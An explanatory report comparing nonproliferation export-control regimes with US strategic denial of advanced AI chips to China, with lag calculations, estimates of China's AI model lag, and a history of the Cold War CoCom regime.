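# Nonproliferation and the denial of chips to China: two purposes of export control

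## Export controls, the four supplier regimes and AI chips

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or technical know-how can be sent abroad. States apply these rules to weapons and to dual-use items, which are goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Since the 1970s, groups of supplier states have coordinated their rules to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the missiles that carry them, from spreading to more countries. Export controls with this purpose are called nonproliferation controls.

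Since 2018 the United States has also increasingly restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says the restrictions are meant to stop China from using US technology to improve its armed forces and to preserve the US lead in technology. The second motive is strategic denial, which means using export controls to keep a particular rival behind in a technology. It has little to do with preventing the spread of a weapon. Nonproliferation and strategic denial are easy to confuse because they use the same legal mechanisms.

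### The parts of an export control

The rules for missile exports are a good example because they are short and use every part of the export control system. Thirty-five governments follow them through the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal understanding among suppliers.

The first part is a control list, an agreed technical description of the items that need a licence. The MTCR list has two categories. The upper category covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, along with their engines, guidance sets and other major subsystems. The lower category covers less sensitive components, many of them dual-use, and complete systems that can reach 300 km, whatever their payload. An exporter can tell from a product's specifications whether it is on the list, without knowing anything about the customer.

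Exporters must apply for a licence to export an item on the list, and officials decide whether to grant it, so listing is not a ban. The secretariat of the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items as the MTCR covers missiles, describes its members' licensing as a form of monitoring. Officials refuse an export, it says, only when they have a particular concern that someone will divert the item to a weapons programme.

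How often officials refuse depends on the licensing policy, the standing instruction on how to treat applications. For the upper missile category, the policy is a strong presumption of denial, which means officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, whatever the buyer's stated purpose. For the lower category, they weigh each case, and the presumption applies only if the exporting government judges that the goods are for delivering weapons of mass destruction. Only exports of factories for making upper-category systems are prohibited absolutely. Much of a control's severity comes from the licensing policy, so one government can readily approve exports that another with an identical control list almost never approves.

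Buyers exploit gaps in control lists. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the regime for nuclear exports, governments learned in the early 1990s that a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had been running a secret weapons programme. It had bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build listed equipment. The suppliers responded in 1992 with a second list, for dual-use items. In 2004 they added an end-use control, which requires authorisation even for an unlisted item if it is or may be intended for a nuclear explosive activity. The MTCR governments had made a similar "catch-all" control compulsory for themselves in 2003.

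An end-user control works the same way but depends on who receives the item. The newest case is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in a group of countries that includes China.

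Nothing in these parts ties export controls to nonproliferation. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, finds that the United States has used export controls to keep foreign actors from getting certain goods, to stop Americans from selling certain goods even where buyers can easily get them elsewhere, and to signal disapproval. Casey's examples cover biological agents, chipmaking machines and horses bound for slaughter. SIPRI defines export controls more narrowly. It says they traditionally apply to all recipients and serve shared security aims, while trade sanctions single out a state or end user to change its behaviour, though it concedes that the goals of the two have blurred. The chip restrictions have the legal form of an export control but single out recipients as a sanction does.

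### The four regimes

A government that controls exports on its own may achieve little. If another country makes the same product, the buyer goes there, and the exporter at home loses the sale. Even if no other country makes it, someone abroad can buy it lawfully and ship it on. Casey traces this worry in US law to 1969, when Congress began requiring presidents to consider whether a product was available from other sources before restricting it. The remedy is for suppliers to coordinate, which they now do through four standing groups. The table gives each group's founding year and shows which of four large powers belong. It follows the participant lists that the regimes publish and, for India's entry into the Wassenaar Arrangement, NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

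| Regime | Founded | What it covers | United States | Russia | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material, equipment and technology; related dual-use items | Yes | Yes | Yes (2004) | No |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological weapons precursors, agents and equipment | Yes | No | No | Yes (2018) |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, drones and related technology | Yes | Yes (1995) | No | Yes (2016) |
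| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use items | Yes | Yes | No | Yes (2017) |

The Australia Group is the only one of the four regimes without Russia. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, notes that many states and experts have looked to it for that reason since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. India belongs to the three regimes that China is not in, but not to the NSG. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NSG members have turned down India's bids because it is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

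China applied to the other three regimes in the 2000s. SIPRI reports that the applications stalled over members' concerns about Chinese proliferation, and that China's own interest then declined. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, China applied to that regime in 2004, and the members refused because Chinese entities were still providing sensitive technology to countries developing ballistic missiles, such as North Korea. The members were worried about China as a seller, whereas the chip restrictions treat China as a buyer, a concern that three of the four regimes have had little to do with.

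The four supplier regimes are informal. No treaty created them, and their guidelines are not legally binding. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can keep an item off a list or an applicant out of the group. None of them issues or refuses licences. The NSG takes no collective decisions on licence applications, and neither does the MTCR, whose members apply its guidelines on the basis of "sovereign national discretion". Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the decision to transfer or refuse an item is the sole responsibility of each participating state.

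Technical experts from the member governments debate how to describe each controlled item, such as how precise a machine tool or how pure a chemical must be for the control to apply. If every government agrees, the description goes on the common list. Each government then writes it into national law, and national officials handle export license applications. In September 2026, for instance, the European Commission updated the EU's list to match decisions that three of the regimes had taken in 2025 and further commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the additions included some advanced computing chips. Many states outside the regimes also copy the lists, partly to meet their duty under a 2004 UN Security Council resolution to keep weapons of mass destruction from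 terrorists and other non-state groups.

Members also need a way to stop a rival supplier from taking an order that one of them has refused. Under the "no undercut" policy of the Australia Group and the MTCR, a government must consult the member that refused an application before it approves essentially the same one. The NSG expects similar consultation. The Wassenaar Arrangement has no such rule (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Fact Sheet*, 2023), so one member may approve a sale that another has turned down.

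That gap matters for chips because Wassenaar is the regime that fits them best. Its dual-use list has one category for electronics and another for computers, whereas the other three regimes cover such goods only where they relate to a particular class of weapon. Wassenaar also succeeded CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western states restricted technology to the Soviet bloc and China. Unlike CoCom's practice, Wassenaar's founding text does not target any state.

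### Why governments can control AI chips

To train a large AI model, a developer repeatedly adjusts billions of numerical settings using enormous quantities of data. Running the finished model takes further arithmetic for every answer. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip does thousands at once, with fast memory close by to supply the data. The number and quality of the chips a developer can use therefore limit how large a model it can train and how many users it can serve. Older chips can do the same calculations, but the developer needs more of them, and more electricity and time. A chip control can therefore raise the cost of AI and lengthen the lag, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level, but it cannot make AI impossible for anyone.

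Such a control is feasible because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, identifies three scarce inputs to a modern AI chip. The logic die does the computing, and TSMC of Taiwan makes it. High-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC also does the advanced packaging, which joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. Further up the supply chain, the Dutch firm ASML is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines for printing the finest circuits. Epoch AI also estimates that four American chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, together took over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025.

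AI chips took only about 12% of advanced logic production in the same year. The rest went into phones, personal computers and other products. Controls on memory and packaging would therefore do much less damage to ordinary electronics than controls on logic, since nearly everyone who buys those two inputs is building AI hardware.

High-bandwidth memory shows how quickly such a restriction can take effect. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of it, worth some $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. New US controls then effectively ended the Korean company's sales to China within months. By the second half of 2025, the four American designers were consuming nearly all of the world's supply. The controls explain only part of this shift, because the designers' own demand was also rising steeply.

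Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But a developer can use chips without owning them. It can rent them over the internet, from a data centre in a third country if necessary, so the chips never enter its own country. The November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to close this gap.

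When NSG experts consider an item for their dual-use list, they ask whether proliferators have actually sought it, how many suppliers it has, how large its ordinary civilian use is, and whether there is another technical path to the same result. These questions give a rough way to compare chips with older controlled goods. AI chips have fewer suppliers than most machine tools or chemicals, which makes them easier to control, but their large civilian use makes them harder to control. Officials can name and forbid the end use of a vacuum pump for an enrichment plant, whereas the same rack of chips may serve a shopping site and a weapons laboratory on the same day. Officials therefore have to rely more on who the buyer is, which pushes the controls towards naming countries and companies.

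Another difficulty is that Taiwan, where TSMC does most of its manufacturing, does not participate in any of the four regimes. The United States, South Korea and the Netherlands, where other suppliers are based, all take part in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

### Unfit, or politically awkward

Two different doubts are often raised together about using institutions built to stop the spread of weapons to hold back one great power: whether the institutions can do it, and what harm it would do. Casey records that after Wassenaar's founding, some members of Congress doubted that it could effectively coordinate controls that target other countries. SIPRI warns that widespread use of controls against specific states could undermine the legitimacy of the regimes and of export controls in general.

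An institution is *unfit* for a task if it cannot do it with its present members, mandate and way of making decisions. It is a *politically awkward* place for the task if it can do it, but only by causing diplomatic problems, such as protests, retaliation or the loss of cooperation on something else. Governments have to change an unfit institution's rules or go elsewhere, but they can still use a politically awkward one if they decide that the result justifies these problems.

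To hold a rival back in chips, suppliers need to agree on which chips and machines to list, revise the list as the technology changes, refuse the same buyers, and keep any one supplier from selling what the others withhold. A regime might write and update the list well but have no way to make its members refuse sales.

A veto is the hardest case to classify. Under a consensus rule, a member that blocks a new entry on a control list leaves the others unable to act through the regime, however much they are willing to sacrifice. This counts as unfitness by the definition above for as long as the rule and the membership stay the same, although the problem could also be called political because the member chose to block the entry.

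## What each kind of control aims at and how success is measured

The two kinds of export control have different aims, so an institution suited to one may not suit the other. Nonproliferation controls are meant to limit the number of states that have a capability. Officials set a threshold for having it, such as a working nuclear explosive or a rocket that can carry 500 kg over 300 km, and that threshold can stay the same for decades. They succeed if no further state reaches it. Strategic denial targets a single rival. Officials try to make that rival's lag as long as possible, and they measure the lag against the leader's technology, which keeps improving.

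Enemies can share the aim of nonproliferation. A government that has nuclear weapons may want nobody else to get them, whatever it thinks of the other nuclear powers, and a government without them may agree because it fears its neighbours. China can never be a partner in strategic denial, because any time the United States gains comes at China's expense. A third country will take part only if it also worries about China or if Washington makes it worthwhile.

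If a government targeted by nonproliferation controls gives up its weapons programme and lets inspectors confirm it, suppliers have much less reason to refuse its orders. If China promised never to build a particular weapon, it would still lag just as far behind in chips, which is what strategic denial aims for. Strategic denial ends when the leading country stops treating the other as a rival, or when the rival can make what it needs at home and the control no longer has any effect.

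Strategic denial aims only to delay, so its success is measured by how long the delay lasts. For nonproliferation, much of the value of delay is that it leaves time for events that may resolve the problem, such as a change of government or a negotiated settlement. If a state gets the bomb ten years late, the world has one fewer nuclear state during those years, but the state still becomes a nuclear power.

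A fixed threshold is a simplification. In a review of recent scholarship for *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), the historian Hal Brands notes that a state may need several years after its first nuclear test before it can deliver a weapon in war. During those years, suppliers can still withhold missile parts the state needs. Officials also care which state crosses the threshold, which a simple count of states doesn't show.

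### Working out a lag

Suppose that the leader's level in some technology, such as its total computing power, multiplies by the same factor every year. The lag is then the time the leader took to grow from the follower's present level to its own:

lag in years = ln(leader's level / follower's level) / ln(yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If a leader has eight times the follower's computing power and grows fourfold a year, then one year ago it had twice the follower's present level. Fourfold growth in a year means doubling every six months, so half a year before that the leader was level with today's follower. The lead is therefore one and a half years, which matches the formula, ln 8 / ln 4 = 1.5.

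A lag is hard to lengthen in a fast-moving field because it grows only with the logarithm of the gap. If a control halved the follower's computing power in this example, where levels quadruple each year, the gap would grow from eightfold to sixteenfold, but the lag would grow only from 1.5 to 2 years. To add a full year, the control would have to remove three-quarters of the follower's supply. In a field where levels only double each year, the same eightfold gap is a lag of three years.

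The formula also assumes that both sides grow at the same rate. If the follower's computing power only doubles each year, it needs three years to reach the leader's present level, even though the leader passed the follower's present level eighteen months ago. "China is eighteen months behind" could then be true of the past but greatly understate how long China will take to reach the leader's present level.

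Two hypothetical outcomes show how the aims can conflict. In both, the leader starts at 800 on some scale and quadruples each year, while the rival starts at 50. A state can build a dangerous weapon once it reaches 100.

| Invented outcome | New states above the threshold | Rival's lag |
|---|---|---|
| The rival rises to 100 and no other state does | 1 | 1.5 years |
| The rival stays at 50 and four small states reach 100 | 4 | 2 years |

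An official in charge of nonproliferation would prefer the outcome in which only the rival crosses the threshold, since it adds one holder instead of four. An official in charge of strategic denial would prefer the outcome in which the four small states cross, and would object to it only if they helped the rival. The two officials could also disagree about a single event. If the leader had reached 3,200 by the time the rival reached 100, the rival's lag would be 2.5 years. The first official would count this as a failure because the rival crossed the threshold, while the second would count it as a success because the rival fell further behind.

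### How US officials have stated the aim

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made the clearest official statement about the chip controls in a speech in September 2022. The prepared text, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), describes the earlier policy as a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. Sullivan said this approach no longer suited the times and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

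Both the old policy and the new one are stated in terms of a lag, not a threshold. The sliding scale treated a certain lag as long enough, so whenever American companies brought out a new generation of chips, officials could allow exports of an older one and still keep the lag they wanted. Under Sullivan's standard no lag is long enough, so the arrival of a better chip is no longer a reason to allow exports of the previous one.

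In the passage on export controls, Sullivan spoke of competitors without naming China. The only country he named there was Russia, the target of that year's restrictions after it invaded Ukraine. He concluded from those restrictions that export controls could be more than a preventive tool, because they could impose costs on an adversary and wear down its forces in the field. This further use is closer to a wartime embargo than to either of the two aims.

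Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department runs the controls, told a defence conference in California in December 2023 that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China. She added, "No way are we gonna let them catch up" (Breaking Defense, *‘Game on’*, 2023). She also said, "We cannot let China get these chips. Period" (Martin, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*, 2023).

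Raimondo justified the policy partly in nonproliferation terms, saying that supercomputing and AI chips in the wrong hands were as deadly as any weapon. But the remedy she described was strategic denial. Her department had been restricting sales company by company, which she compared to whack-a-mole because China could set up new firms. She said the department was becoming more serious about "countrywide controls" that withheld a whole class of technology. Under such controls, a buyer's conduct matters much less than its country.

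Raimondo was also asking Congress for money, so she had every reason to make the danger sound large. Her export control bureau had a budget of about $200 million, which she said was the same as ten years earlier. Sullivan's text is better evidence of what the administration intended, because it sets out a change of policy and gives the reason for it. Raimondo and Sullivan agree on the main point, that the United States wanted to stay as far ahead of a rival as it could.

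### Whether supplier controls kept the number of nuclear states down

Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, later gave them up. That looks like a success for nonproliferation, but to credit export controls with it, a researcher has to estimate how many states would have built the bomb without those controls.

Most studies credit a much larger set of policies than supplier controls alone. Bell and colleagues (2023) summarise research on how the United States and the regimes it led have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The successes they list include pressing or persuading West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to abandon their programmes, and using sanctions to deter other states from starting one. They also list leverage over civilian nuclear energy, where supplier controls have most of their effect, but it is one item among many. South Korea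 depended on American troops as well as on foreign reactor parts, so its decision to stop cannot be used to determine how much the parts mattered.

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) concludes that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, which contradicts earlier studies. The paper presents a mathematical model of how states behave under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tests it on data about how the two superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. These data are evidence of whether the superpowers enforced the treaty. The conclusion that the regime reduced proliferation is derived from the model, so it is only as reliable as the model.

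Their work also explains why the regime's effect is hard to see. A government may forgo nuclear weapons because it expects others to stop its neighbours from getting them. The regime has then influenced that government without anyone refusing it an export licence, so a count of refused exports would miss the effect. Counting treaty members that never built a bomb would overstate the effect, because many of them never wanted one.

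The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe, who studies the market for nuclear technology, explains the small number of nuclear states largely by how much suppliers competed. Suppliers have a commercial reason to compete for buyers, and in the 1950s a free market emerged in which they competed intensely. By her account, that market played a key role in India's nuclear programme, and by the 1970s other countries looked likely to follow India. If she is right, successful control depends on suppliers restraining themselves together. The same reasoning applies to chips, but the main potential sellers of nuclear technology included both superpowers, and both wanted restraint. Chip suppliers lack that advantage.

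Supplier controls leaked, as with the secret programme that relied on unlisted goods. The lists may still have made that programme slower and more expensive, which would be a partial success, but there is much stronger evidence that the whole package of policies worked than that export controls worked on their own. Researchers who try to estimate CoCom's effect on Soviet technology face the same difficulty.

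### How far behind China is

Lag is easier to measure than the number of bombs that controls prevented, because companies release AI models publicly and anyone can test them. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

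Companies release models at irregular intervals, so a Chinese model's score rarely matches an American one exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three ways to estimate the lag despite this. An analyst can compare the Chinese model's release date with that of the American model that scored just above it, or with that of the one just below. The third way is to fit a smooth line through each country's scores and measure the time between the lines. Matching to a neighbouring model over- or underestimates the lag, and scaling01 prefers fitting lines.

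DeepSeek's V3.2, which came out on 1 December 2025, shows how the methods compare. It scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.0 about eight months earlier, and OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 seven and a half months earlier. The leading American model in the data was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 154.0. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, Epoch AI estimates, so a gap of 9.4 points is worth eight months. (The index rises by a steady number of points instead of multiplying, so division takes the place of the logarithms.)

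The close agreement is partly luck. Epoch AI's margin of error for V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2, a range equivalent to about five months of progress. The agreement also depends on which Chinese model is used. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 had already scored slightly higher than V3.2 in July 2025, only four months after Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Newspapers more often report the gap as a percentage, and by that measure it seems to be vanishing. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index describes the gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%.

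These percentages are consistent with a lag of eight months. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 6% below Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's index, which corresponded to an eight-month lag. A percentage also depends on where the scale starts. Epoch AI fixed its scale by setting one model at 130 and another at 150. Had it chosen 30 and 50, V3.2 would be 17% below Gemini 3 Pro, but the lag would still be eight months. Months are therefore the better measure for judging strategic denial.

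The Stanford report says that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas Epoch AI has the United States ahead throughout. The two must be using different tests, and a model that is good at only one kind of task is less likely to top a broad index. In November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. The estimates in months put China six to nine months behind, much less than the couple of years that Raimondo claimed in 2023, though she was speaking of chips and supercomputing as well as AI models. None of these estimates covers models that companies have built but not released.

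### What the controls contributed to the lag

An eight-month lag is evidence that the controls work only if the lag would have been shorter without them. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, when the United States was already restricting chips, so it includes no period before the controls. A steady lag is equally consistent with controls that did nothing and controls that stopped China from catching up.

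The controls act first on chips, where the gap between American and Chinese companies is wide. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned less than the remaining 29%, since that share also includes other American companies and the rest of the world. The computing power that Chinese companies rent is in addition to what they own.

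A gap in computing power does not produce an equal gap in what models can do. In July 2025 the American company xAI released Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 100 times as much training computation as Qwen3, a model Alibaba released the same month. If training computation grows fourfold a year, an illustrative assumption, a hundredfold gap is a lag of more than three years. Yet Grok 4 scored only about two points higher on the index, equivalent to two months of progress. In August OpenAI's GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with less than a seventh of its training computation. Epoch AI labels its estimates for the two American models speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change this conclusion.

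Skill in using computation evidently makes up for a good deal of missing hardware. Bloomberg Intelligence contrasts American laboratories, which use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximise performance, with Chinese firms, which work more economically and may give up some performance. The Chinese firms may have learned to economise because chips were scarce, in which case the controls have both limited their hardware and made them more efficient, and the two effects partly cancel out. Chinese developers can also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Ahmed lists both export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories, so if the lag grows in 2027, the chip controls may not be the reason.

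The best evidence that the controls work is therefore about inputs, such as the collapse of Samsung's memory sales to China. It is much harder to tell how many months of lag that produced, and the published lag estimates do not establish it.

These figures also don't count how many actors hold a dangerous capability. In July 2026, the American testing body CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at cyberattack tasks than the newest frontier models. That is good news for strategic denial. But Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numerical settings needed to run it, within two weeks of its release. A nonproliferation official would ask whether Kimi K3 was above some dangerous level, because if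 it was, every government and criminal group with suitable hardware would soon have the same capability.

Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models with published weights, from any country, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Strategic denial could therefore be effective even while proliferation is very rapid, much as in the invented case where the rival stays behind and four small states cross the threshold.

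### Whether nonproliferation also protects the strong

A sceptic can object that the contrast makes nonproliferation look better than it is. States that already have the bomb gain a great deal when nobody else gets one, and they may be holding back weaker countries just as the United States is trying to hold back China.

*Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin 2015) argues that since 1945 the United States has worked to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons to protect itself from nuclear attack and keep its freedom of action, since even a small state with a bomb can deter a large one. It has used treaties, alliances, sanctions and even preventive military action. In Gavin's view, the United States did not do this to provide global security, though greater security may have been a by-product.

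Gavin also finds that the United States applied these measures to "friend and foe alike", often regardless of ideology. Chip controls differ substantially, because Washington wants its allies to have advanced chips and China to go without. But Julia Macdonald, another of the forum's reviewers, suspects that Washington was gentler over nuclear weapons with the friends it needed most. For example, it could have made the sale of fighter aircraft to Israel conditional on Israel signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but did not. Brands quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, as saying of the American objection to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

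Coe and Vaynman call the superpowers' cooperation collusion and explain why two enemies would collude. Most states prefer a world in which nobody new has the bomb to one in which everybody does, so they comply voluntarily. A few want it regardless and have to be coerced, which is feasible only because they are few. Each superpower also needs the other's help, partly to share the work of coercion and partly because restraining its own allies while its enemy armed others would put it at a disadvantage. Both had learned that allies with the bomb become difficult, the United States from France and the Soviet Union from China.

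Nonproliferation could also benefit the states under pressure, whereas China gains no such benefit from lagging in chips. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, describes proliferation as a large number of prisoner's dilemmas between neighbouring rivals. Each rival does better by arming whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had armed. The superpowers could use a suitable mix of threats and bribes to move such pairs to the outcome that both rivals preferred.

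The historian Leopoldo Nuti, also writing in the forum, doubts that trouble with allies caused the collusion. He points out that in the 1950s the United States shared nuclear weapons with NATO instead of joining Moscow to stop their spread. He attributes the change to Soviet strategic parity, the point at which Soviet missiles could reach American cities and both sides badly needed to avoid a war. He adds that Moscow's main worry was a German bomb. He argues that both governments put their larger rivalry first when nonproliferation conflicted with it.

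Nuti's objection is about the superpowers' motive, but they cooperated whatever their motive was. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), a summary of research by Jeffrey Colgan and Nicholas Miller, describes how both superpowers began sharing civilian nuclear technology with their allies in the 1950s and soon afterwards created the International Atomic Energy Agency together, to put safeguards on that help. Later they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They did all this at the height of the Cold War, and each remained free to improve its own arsenal. The sceptic is right that nonproliferation serves the strong, but unlike a policy of keeping one rival as far behind as possible, it could serve two strong rivals at once.

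## CoCom, the Cold War regime directed at a named rival

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies jointly practised strategic denial against the Soviet bloc and China through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Unlike the four present regimes, CoCom existed to hold back particular countries, so its record is the best evidence of what such a policy requires and can achieve.

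The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress, describes how CoCom worked. CoCom began operations in January 1950 with the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg as members. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the membership to 17.

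CoCom's members signed no treaty and may never have put their agreement in writing. Casey reports that the US government kept the committee's existence secret until 1953 and that the committee never published its lists. Secrecy let European governments deny taking part, both to voters who might object and to a Soviet government that might retaliate. Even in 1979, West German officials expected CoCom to collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it.

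### How a sale went through CoCom

CoCom kept three lists: one for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which had three grades of control. They agreed to sell the most sensitive items only with CoCom's permission. Less sensitive items had a quantity limit. Members could sell the least sensitive items freely, provided that they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

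A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government. If that government supported the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception, and the members' representatives considered the request at a weekly meeting in Paris. They had 18 days to decide but could extend the deadline. Approval had to be unanimous, so any member could block another member's sale.

In 1977 the members refused only 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected to 30 of those. The low refusal rate understates the veto's effect. Most firms tried not to apply for sales they expected to be refused, according to a US National Academies panel's *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987). US officials could also delay a sale for months without refusing it.

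*Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) follows one such sale through government archives. In 1974 the French subsidiary of Control Data, an American computer maker, won a $6.7 million contract to supply China with a computer for offshore oil exploration. The company needed a US licence as well as CoCom's approval, and it applied for the licence in May 1975. US officials wanted assurance that the Chinese military would not use the machine, but China refused on-site inspections. After more than a year, the officials settled for a company technician who would stay at the site for 18 months but would not have unrestricted access to the computer. The US delegate withdrew the American objection in October 1976, and the computer reached China in September 1979. Even a buyer whose application succeeded could therefore wait about five years for delivery.

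The members also had to agree unanimously to add an item to a list or remove one. The National Academies panel thought this rule was right for additions, since all the members had to believe in a new control. It thought the rule was harmful for removals, because one country could keep an item on the list after the others had stopped believing in the control, and those countries might then enforce it laxly.

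A government could defy a refusal by declaring a "national interest exception", but a US official counted only about 12 of these in 30 years. More often, governments kept awkward sales away from CoCom, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

### How the United States put pressure on its allies

CoCom could not punish its members, and its decisions were not legally binding. In the early years, American aid made up for this. Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in US aid in 1949, while its trade with Eastern Europe came to only about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, any country that sold restricted goods to the Soviet bloc risked losing US aid.

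No president carried out the threat. The act let a president continue aid if stopping it would harm US security, and an exception from CoCom gave him grounds to do so. The exceptions procedure spared the US government fights with its allies. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than the aid, and the threat had lost much of its force.

The United States also claimed authority over American goods after they left the country. A French firm that had bought equipment under a US licence, for example, needed another US licence to resell it. The National Academies panel found that foreign firms often ignored this requirement, and it met strong opposition to the rule in every country it visited.

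Two disputes over pipelines show the limits of US pressure. In 1962 the United States tried to stop its allies from selling large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. The United States went through NATO because it knew Britain would not agree in CoCom. It had the most leverage over West Germany, which made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain ignored the order. The pipeline was finished only about a year late, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe-making industry in response.

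The second dispute followed Poland's declaration of martial law in 1981. The United States imposed sanctions that also applied to European companies supplying a Siberian gas pipeline, and European governments told the companies to fulfil their contracts anyway. Lind and Mastanduno conclude in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Texas National Security Review, 2025) that the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union but caused a crisis within NATO.

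### From harsher to milder treatment of China

CoCom's members could tighten or loosen controls on each target separately. During the Korean War they set up a special committee for China and restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union. They ended this "China differential" in 1957. Gong finds that they introduced a second differential in 1969, covering 42 items, to hinder China's nuclear weapons testing. The United States kept its own total embargo on China until 1971.

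Ford (2022), a former US assistant secretary of state, gives a simpler account in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*. He says that CoCom was tougher on China than on the Soviet Union until 1972, when President Nixon sought Chinese help against Moscow, and then treated the two countries alike. Policy did change around 1972, but the rules changed more slowly. By March 1975 the members had removed 41 of the 42 items, leaving only computers.

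In the 1980s the difference favoured China. China got its own CoCom category in 1980 and was labelled a "friendly, nonaligned country" in 1983, and Western governments simplified their procedures for it again in 1985. Officials set a "green line", a technical level below which members could sell to China without consulting CoCom. A US government paper in the CIA's files proposed a matching "red line" for American licences, above which officials would lean towards refusal.

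The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987) shows how much this changed. The value of approved US licences for exports to China rose from $374 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion in 1985. Difficult cases that the Commerce Department referred to other agencies or to CoCom still took more than 200 days on average in December 1986.

West German officials warned in 1979 that favouring China might cause CoCom to disintegrate, but the regime survived. China received milder treatment because it had become useful against the Soviet Union and had opened its economy to the West, even though it kept its nuclear weapons. A regime for strategic denial can ease its controls on a country in this way without losing its purpose, because its members care mainly about which countries threaten them.

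### Strategic embargo or economic warfare

CoCom's members never fully agreed on its purpose. In an earlier history of CoCom, on which Casey draws, Michael Mastanduno, co-author of the 2025 study, distinguishes a strategic embargo, which withholds goods of direct military value, from economic warfare, which aims to weaken the rival's whole economy. The case for economic warfare is that a richer rival can afford more weapons.

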